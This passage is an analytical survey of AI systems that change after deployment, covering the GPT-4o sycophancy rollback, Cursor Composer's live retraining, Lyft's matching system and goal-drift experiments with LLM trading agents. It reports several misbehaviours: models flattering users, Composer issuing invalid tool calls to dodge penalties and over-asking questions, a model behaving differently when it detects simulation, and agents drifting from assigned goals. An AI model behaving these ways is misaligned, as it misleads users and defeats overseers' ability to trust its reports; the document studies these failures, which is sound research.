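Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correcting one, and $\beta = 2$. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A model that agreed 30% of the time would go to 54%, while one that knew the subject well and agreed only 1% of the time would go to just under 3%.

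To see how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses earned the higher average reward. When they sampled more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Stronger optimization of these learned rewards therefore makes some answers worse. OpenAI's reward models may behave differently.

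### The rule, the reward and the use

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The version dated 11 April, two weeks before the launch, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and should act as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The specification rejects a reply that promises forgiveness if the user is truly sorry, because the assistant may not tell even a kind white lie.

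The specification affects a model only to the extent that training instills it, and it was one of several influences on the reward mixture. *SpecEval* (2025) measured the gap between specification and behavior in other models by generating test cases from written specifications and using language models to judge the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers who publish such specifications should also report how closely their models follow them.

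OpenAI says that users were turning to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier. This is virtual drift. Someone wondering whether to leave a partner needed an honest answer in 2024 too, but such conversations had become more common. The drift did not cause the flattery, but it made it more harmful. The launch tests also no longer matched how people used the product, since OpenAI acknowledges that personal advice was not a primary focus at the time. Counting conversation topics, which requires no labels, could have shown that the tests needed updating.

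The intended goal stayed the same, but OpenAI moved the training objective away from it. This was goal misspecification, meaning the reward was wrong, rather than drift in the world. Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback, and OpenAI would hardly consider a thumbs-up for praising a bad plan correct. The model also flattered people in ordinary conversations from the start, so the failure didn't depend on unfamiliar situations.

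Part of the behaviour could still be closer to misgeneralization. If users had mostly rewarded harmless encouragement, for example about a poem, and the model extended this to encouraging somebody's rage, many of the rewards would have been acceptable. OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the two explanations, and it calls its account of the cause an early assessment.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

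Offline tests run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and their results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

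In the *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the candidate model, known internally as HH, to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The test relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its support for the update was only partly independent. If users reward flattery, we should expect a model trained on their ratings to do well in such a test.

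Returning to the product is not clear evidence of benefit either. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. A reward model can also predict what users like very accurately and still be a poor guide to what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested a reward model that predicts how often users will react to a response with "Love". Its predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95 across ten past updates, but the paper warns that the model used alone would give too much weight to positive tone.

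Only the expert testers noticed the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern was never formally recorded.

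OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and the testers' subjective warning. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison considers trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake. None of the metrics measured the behaviour that worried the testers, so good results were not evidence against the warning and deserved less weight than they got.

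Monitoring after launch worked faster than any of these checks, partly because users complained publicly and at once. OpenAI had recognized the problem by the third day after the rollout began. But such monitoring depends on users who notice the flattery and dislike it, since those who believe the chatbot's praise have no reason to complain.

### What the rollback could and could not undo

OpenAI changed the system prompt quickly, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training. The rollback removed the faulty model within about a day. The main advantage of keeping the previous version ready is that staff can stop a failure before they understand its cause.

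Rolling back an update restores any faults in the earlier version. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. An older version was probably available, but restoring it would also have undone the March gains in mathematics, science and coding, which came in the same update as the sycophancy.

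A rollback also could not reverse what people had done on the chatbot's advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and the reporting doesn't establish how many would have happened with a less agreeable model. But they show that harm in this setting can be permanent even though the software change is easy to reverse.

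### Whether later models and tests improved

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. That may help if people come to regret bad advice, but users can stay satisfied with a sycophantic model for a long time.

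The clearest improvement came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. This resembles a correction that Shapira and colleagues derive, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5, standard model | GPT-5, reasoning model |
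|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in sycophancy in live conversations, free users | Baseline | −69% | Not reported |
| Change in sycophancy in live conversations, paid users | Baseline | −75% | Not reported |

The results from live conversations are more convincing because they came from a random sample of responses to real users, though OpenAI called them preliminary. But a model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn forms of sycophancy that the score misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement detectors make errors that training can exploit, particularly when agreement is implicit. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, describes subtler flattery as a large short-term improvement, but raises the concern that flattery users can't recognize would be more dangerous.

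OpenAI has since expanded its tests to related harms. In October 2025, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) released a set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. These tests address the gap between rule and reward more directly.

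OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

A launch in August 2026 tested the new policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that month's update of ChatGPT's default models, covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 0.967 with the previous default model to 0.901 with the larger of the two new models, a statistically significant decline. Tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the models while it investigated the disagreement.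 As in April 2025, reassuring results from live users outweighed a warning. This time, however, the live test looked for bad responses instead of measuring whether users were pleased, and OpenAI published the conflicting result. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than the larger August model on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. It also describes teaching the model the Model Spec through many worked examples.

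Research on other companies' models suggests that sycophancy is common. In the Stanford study that Lee describes, 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others endorsed the user's conduct 49 percentage points more often, on average, than people who had answered the same requests for advice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training to match human preferences amplified sycophancy, and larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

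## Cursor's coding model: retraining on users every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. At that rate, it could have released 14 versions in the three days OpenAI took to recognize that its GPT-4o update was faulty. This speed helps Composer keep up with changes in programmers' work, but Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward.

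Composer is an agent. Given a request such as "fix the login bug", it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor's older model, Tab, only suggests the next edit as a programmer types.

### The five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a *checkpoint*, and collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions.
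2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint goes through several sets of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

Cursor has not published its reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a response. Turning user behavior into a reward can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code completion system that counts pressing Tab to accept a suggestion as success and doing nothing for ten seconds as rejection, so a programmer who reads a suggestion for eleven seconds before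 accepting it would already have been counted as rejecting it.

Composer first learns in simulated coding sessions, but engineers can simulate a computer much more faithfully than they can simulate the person using it. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and then behave differently. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

Training on real users also has drawbacks. In a simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the results. With a real user it gets only one attempt, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data. Bad attempts also hurt real users, so the model has to be good before this kind of training can start.

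### Why the data have to be fresh

The loop is short partly for mathematical reasons. *Position*, the 2026 paper in favour of continual learning that the first section mentioned, writes the objective for Tab as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation in the editor, $a$ is the model's suggestion, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The average is over the current model's suggestions, which are called *on-policy* data. Data from an earlier checkpoint gradually stop matching the formula as the weights change.

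Suppose an old checkpoint asked a clarifying question on 10% of requests, all of them ambiguous, and users welcomed the questions. Training then raises the share to 30%, so the model starts asking about clear requests too. The old data contain no reactions to questions about clear requests, and reusing that data would raise the share further. Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

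Tab has an even shorter cycle, of 1.5 to 2 hours, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Position* reports that online training led Tab to show 21% fewer suggestions, while users accepted 28% more of those it showed. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the gain was mostly in fewer unwanted interruptions.

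In Cursor's live A/B tests for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or sample sizes. For example, if 10% of users had sent such messages before and the change is relative, about 9.7% did so afterwards. The tutorial site Daily Dose of DS lists kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the training rewards. If so, the A/B tests partly measured what training had optimized, as OpenAI's did in the GPT-4o incident.

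### Two ways Composer avoided a bad reward

The first exploit involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward.

For example, suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average. A broken call gets no reward or penalty because the example is discarded. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, it makes broken calls more likely.

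Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. With the numbers above, a broken call would earn −1, so the honest attempt would be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

The second exploit was subtler because Cursor does want Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward did nothing to discourage it from asking too many. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilize that share.

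Cursor hasn't published the new formula, but a simple version shows the difficulty. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, asking scores higher on average whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of success, however clear the request is. Subtracting 0.4 for each question would lower that threshold to 30%, but it would also discourage questions that the user needed to answer.

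A stable editing rate is therefore only a rough sign of success. Composer could keep the rate steady while asking questions about clear requests and guessing at ambiguous ones. The right rate can also change, since programmers who start giving vaguer instructions need an agent that asks more often.

Cursor has since described tests that come closer to the intended goal. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions an evaluation of how the model handles ambiguous prompts. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) describes tests of when an agent should ask or push back, and when it should trust a decision the user has confirmed. Robinson notes that users differ in the balance they want.

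Both exploits are cases of goal misspecification because the reward itself was wrong. The agents in the mentor experiments asked for help too late, whereas Composer asked too often because asking carried no penalty.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they object, and each attempted exploit becomes a bug report. Jackson's team reasons that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition.

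That condition is hard to meet, and it failed in both disclosed cases. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the dislike never affected the reward. Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate. The post doesn't show users' reactions correcting either exploit through the reward; in both cases, people found the problem and rewrote the rule.

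The argument is still stronger for code than for general conversation, because few programmers like code that crashes, while many ChatGPT users liked the flattery. Users can also help by complaining. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimized its Copilot assistant to maximize acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. After developers objected, GitHub also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

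User feedback is much less helpful for catching faults that appear late. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit contains a security hole that somebody finds three months later, the edit would look like a success until then because it stayed in the code, and Cursor could have completed about 430 training cycles in that time.

Simulated training also has better defences against workarounds than the post suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model was supposed to rebuild deleted features but sometimes recovered them from leftover files. In one case it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Monitoring tools found these workarounds without help from users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments during training,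 and says Cursor adds new behaviour rewards when such habits emerge.

The tests before each release offer another safeguard, though frequent releases can weaken it. Suppose Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the previous one and tolerated a drop of 0.2 points on a benchmark. At nearly five releases a day, the score could fall by about one point a day without any checkpoint failing the test. Cursor could prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

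The benchmark also has to stay out of the training data. CursorBench draws mostly on Cursor's own code, which Robinson says the company keeps out of training. But the newsletter *Model Drop* reports that an earlier copy of that code accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model trained alongside Cursor and released in July 2026. Cursor withdrew the model's CursorBench scores.

Fast retraining can also hide errors from a monitor that uses the same feedback, as the adaptive forests did in the drift-detector experiments. So it helps to track quantities that training does not directly optimize, such as how often Composer makes an edit.

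### The argument for never freezing a model

*Position* defends the general approach and criticizes the usual practice, which it calls *train-then-fix*. Developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it when performance falls below an acceptable level, so performance declines between retrainings and recovers after each one. A *continual learner* instead keeps adjusting and decides for itself when and how to update.

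The paper limits its argument to *measurable deployment*, where the world is too complex for the agent to find an optimal policy with its available resources, but the agent still receives a reward signal after launch. According to the paper, a recommender that observes its users' reactions needs to keep learning because four kinds of change will make any fixed policy outdated, unlike a program that has completely solved draughts. The next table gives the paper's rating of how much each kind of change matters in three cases.

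| Source of change | Example | Cursor Tab | Lyft | Robots trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Recommendations alter users' tastes | Implicit | Primary | Implicit |
| Environment dynamics | Hardware wears out | Implicit | Present | Primary |
| Evolving goals | Regulations or priorities change | Present | Implicit | Implicit |
| Emergent novelty | Situations absent from training | Primary | Present | Present |

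Changing goals are not the main reason for continual learning in any of the three. This matters because a reward based on users' reactions captures only some changes in goals. If programmers come to prefer shorter functions, their reactions change and retraining adjusts the model to match. But they may keep accepting code that uses a software library after their employer bans it for legal reasons, in which case someone has to change the reward.

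### A pendulum that rusts

The paper's own experiment isolates a change in the environment. An agent applies a turning force to a hinged rod to swing it upright and hold it there. In *Rusting Pendulum*, friction at the hinge grows over time. In simplified notation, the rod's angular speed $\omega$ changes in each time step by

$$\Delta\omega = (G + F - b\,\omega)\,\Delta t$$

Here $G$ is the acceleration from gravity, which depends on the rod's position, $F$ is the acceleration from the agent's force, $b$ is the friction coefficient and $\Delta t$ is the step length. If $\Delta t$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 1, friction removes 5% of the rod's speed at each step. The agent needs more force as $b$ grows.

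One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. The researchers also copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. The frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner when friction stayed constant. When friction increased, the copies got worse while the learner stayed close to its best performance, and this pattern held across 30 runs. According to the paper, tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

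The result supports continual learning under favourable conditions, where the goal never changed and the agent received a correct reward at every step. If the owner had decided that the rod should hang down but left the reward unchanged, the continual learner would have been better at achieving a goal the owner no longer had.

### Lyft's matching system

Lyft, a ride-hailing company, provides evidence from a real business. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it began matching drivers to riders with a system that learns continuously. The system estimates a value $V(s)$ for each driver's situation $s$, mainly place and time, which is the money an average driver there can expect to earn from then on. After each match it updates the estimate:

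$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the destination, $d$ is the length of the trip, $\gamma$ discounts later earnings, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $30. One rider would pay $20 to reach a suburb worth $10, and another would pay $15 to reach an airport worth $25. Ignoring the discount, the first trip adds nothing to the $30 and the second adds $10, so the system favours the airport trip despite its lower fare. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that match would raise the estimate for the starting point from $30 to $31. Such estimates adapted quickly in Miami on New Year's Eve, rising well above the previous week's level and later coming back down.

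Lyft could not use an ordinary A/B test, because both groups would share the same drivers and a better distribution of drivers would help both. It ran *switchback* tests instead, turning the new system on and off for whole regions. Conditions took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours.

The new system reduced the share of requests without an available driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere in 2021. An early version had overlooked some complexities of the market and recommended a nontrivial number of poor matches.

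*Position* attributes the gains to online adaptation, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Lyft compared the new system with its earlier, short-sighted algorithm, not with a system that used the same values and updated them weekly, so some of the gains may come simply from accounting for future earnings.

Lyft's reward is also unusually easy to trust, because fares arrive quickly and are measured in dollars, and a bad match delays people by minutes. But it omits some things. A rider going somewhere with few onward fares gets lower priority, other things being equal, and the averages Azagirre and colleagues report would not show whether such riders wait longer.

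### Objections, and the reply on safety

*Position* answers five objections:

- **Existing systems already adapt**, because developers retrain them regularly. The paper accepts that retraining is a form of learning but objects that people usually decide when it happens. By that standard Cursor's loop is a hybrid, since training runs continually while people design and repair the reward.
- **Good offline training generalizes well enough.** The reply is that it gives a better starting point but cannot cover everything a system will meet over a long deployment.
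- **Some deployments don't need continual learning.** The paper agrees, and restricts its claim to measurable deployment.
- **Rewards may be sparse, late or missing.** A robot vacuum cleaner that had sensors checking its work in the factory gets only occasional feedback in a home, and a failing sensor can corrupt what it learns. The paper concedes that its position applies only where the signal "exists and can be trusted".
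- **Fixed policies are safer**, because developers can test them thoroughly before release. The paper answers that fixed policies either degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry risks of their own. It also cites research on safe learning and suggests that continual learners could adapt to new safety rules.

The fourth concession removes more cases than the paper suggests. The paper's examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and how often users accept suggestions. But GitHub found acceptance rates misleading, and the news recommender in the first section could improve its click predictions by changing its readers.

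The reply on safety is right that freezing a system does not make it safe. The sepsis model deteriorated although nobody had changed it. But the fact that fixed policies have risks does not mean that continual learners have smaller ones. The reply also treats human intervention as a weakness of fixed policies, even though human intervention ended both of Composer's exploits. And a new safety rule affects a learner only if somebody adds it to the reward or imposes it as a constraint.

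Frequent updates also limit testing. By the end of a two-week trial of one Composer checkpoint, Cursor could have released 67 newer versions. The paper gives this problem more weight in its practical advice than in its reply. It recommends constant monitoring, fallback policies that can take over from a misbehaving learner, and artificial drift during development to find weaknesses.

### What faster updates repair and what they can worsen

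Fast updating is a good way to fix an outdated policy. If a popular library renames a function, a model retrained every three months could suggest the old name for weeks. Composer's users would reject or correct the old name, and the next few checkpoints could learn from that.

Frequent retraining can make matters worse if the reward omits something. Suppose Composer leaves out a safety check in 2% of its edits, which makes it slightly faster, and users rarely notice. If each update raised that share by 1% of its current value, 144 updates in a month would bring it to 8.4%, while a single update would bring it to 2.02%. Fast retraining helps again once somebody finds the fault, because a model trained on the corrected reward can reach users the same day.

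Longer tasks will probably slow the retraining loop. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, so feedback will come less often but will concern a finished result. Cassano also expects Cursor to lengthen its training cycle eventually.

Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which step caused a bad result, because one bad tool call among hundreds would barely affect the reward for the whole session. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added written feedback at particular points in a session. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainers insert a reminder of the available tools at that point and see how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model to respond that way without the reminder.

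Developers can use this method to target a fault directly, but only if they already know about it. Robinson describes a slower outer loop for finding faults, in which Cursor collects comments, ratings and reports from its own engineers, classifies the weaknesses they reveal, and uses them to design new tests and rewards.

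## Language-model agents that learn from their own experience

An agent built on a language model can behave differently after a month of use, even if the world hasn't changed and nobody has retrained the model. The agent's earlier actions stay in the text it reads before acting again, and many agents also keep notes or rewrite their own instructions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this experience can make an agent stray from its assigned goal or teach it habits that fail on other tasks. Experience could also give an agent lasting new goals, but that is still mostly a forecast.

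### Context, storage and weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by what changes.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The *context*, meaning the text the model reads during a session | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
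| Storage-based | Notes, skills or instructions in files outside the model | Across sessions | Edit or delete the file |
| Parameter-based | The model's weights | Across sessions | Restore an earlier copy of the weights |

The levels can combine. A coding agent might discover in one session that a test suite is slow and save a note about it, and its developer might later train the next version on that session.

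Cursor's frequent retraining changes Composer's weights, whereas the agents in the experiments below learned without any change to theirs. This makes the agents' mistakes easier to repair. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. Restoring old weights also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

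### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated trading task to measure *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. A language model manages a fictional firm's portfolio under a system prompt that assigns it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, the agent sees new prices and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks serves the assigned goal and another serves a competing goal, such as profit, so each purchase shows which goal the agent's behaviour fits.

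The researchers applied four kinds of pressure. The agent read news about rivals' success, received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and had to answer distracting technical questions. Once it had started to drift, it also read articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. In other runs, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards its emissions goal, and to switch back when the fund reached a certain size.

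Two scores compare each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or temporary goal:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks it should have sold. The subscripts $b$ and $e$ mark the baseline and the evaluated run. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2 for actions. If it also ends with 30% of its portfolio in stocks it should have sold, compared with none in the baseline, it scores 0.3 for inaction.

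All four models drifted under pressure when the system prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores for actions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A stronger prompt telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a defensible reading of a vague instruction. A human manager might also conclude that the goal had changed if a fund's stakeholders kept writing that they wanted something else.

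That explanation is weaker for the runs with a temporary goal, because they all used the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, it only occasionally failed to sell some old ones. In general, agents were worse at selling old holdings than at investing new money correctly. When asked for its goal at the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with pressure, GPT-4o mini usually gave one closer to profit than to emissions, and Claude never did.

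Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, so distance from the original instruction alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests the models were continuing the pattern in their own record, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

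Longer runs also suggest that a simple memory limit doesn't explain why agents fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business with runs of over 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses did not clearly correlate with the context filling up. However, the survey identifies *context compaction*, which shortens an agent's record to save space, as one mechanism of goal drift.

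### Taking over a record that has already drifted

Newer models mostly pass the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave the trading task to models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had each model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from profit towards low emissions. They used the current portfolio to measure drift, so an agent could bring its score back to zero by correcting the portfolio. If all the money is invested, the score is the fraction invested in the wrong stocks.

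Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally took the portfolio further in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder test, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, even though the prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget.

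All the models that took over under pressure were given the same drifting run to continue, so the results could depend on quirks of that run. But the experiment resembles a common setup in which a cheap model does the routine work and hands over to a stronger one. A company that tested the stronger model only from a clean start would miss the problem.

Menon and colleagues also found that drift resistance mostly does not follow from obeying the system prompt over the user. When the system prompt and user gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. A model that prioritizes explicit instructions correctly can still be influenced by a long record of examples.

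Inherited drift was weaker in a second environment, a hospital emergency room. The agent was instructed to put insured patients first in the queue, but was under pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Goal drift measures departure from an instruction, so less of it is not always better. In this test, a score of zero means that insured patients go ahead of sicker ones.

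In stream terms, this is agent-induced virtual drift. The assigned goal and the correct trades stay the same, but the agents' own actions create an unfamiliar input, a long record of wrong trades. The experimenters could see each wrong trade immediately, and an agent could reverse it by selling the stock. In real work, some actions are harder to reverse, and each action may look reasonable by itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that checking the finished work may reveal a deviation only after the agent has put in considerable effort. It proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift while the first is still working.

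### Five rounds of easy problems

An agent can also change without anyone pushing it towards another goal. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave small language models mathematics problems and a choice between a coding tool and direct reasoning. They deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for direct reasoning, and awarded 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

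Before the test, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with the GRPO algorithm, giving it 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the tool. They trained another with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. During the test, a record of easy problems and their rewards accumulated in the prompt over five rounds, and after each round the models tried the hard problems.

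| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 157 hard problems. If that is its size, the GRPO model solved 22 fewer problems at the end, which is probably more than chance, and the untrained model solved seven fewer, which could easily be noise. Tool use clearly fell for all three Qwen models.

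Han and colleagues describe the general process as a shift from trained constraints to "self-interested" strategies that earn higher rewards. The mathematics experiment fits that description poorly. Using the tool lowers the reward by an extra 0.5 points, so on a hard problem it increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem, it would have to raise that chance by about 42 percentage points. A reward-maximizing agent would therefore skip the tool on easy problems and keep using it on hard ones wherever it helped. Instead, the GRPO model's average reward on hard problems fell from about 2.47 to 1.97 points, because it avoided about 0.2 points in penalties but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers.

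This looks like a changed habit rather than a changed goal. The model kept using a method that had worked on recent problems, even where it worked less well. One could still argue that it had learned to value low costs for their own sake. Making the tool free would help distinguish these explanations. Tool use should recover if the model was avoiding the cost, and stay low if it was repeating its recent behaviour. In either case, deleting the record would restore the original behaviour, because the weights never changed.

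A habit can still do as much damage as a wrong goal. The feedback on every easy problem was correct, but "reason directly" and "use the tool when it helps" led to the same actions there. The two rules led to different actions only on the hard problems, just as the possible goals in CoinRun did only when the coin was moved.

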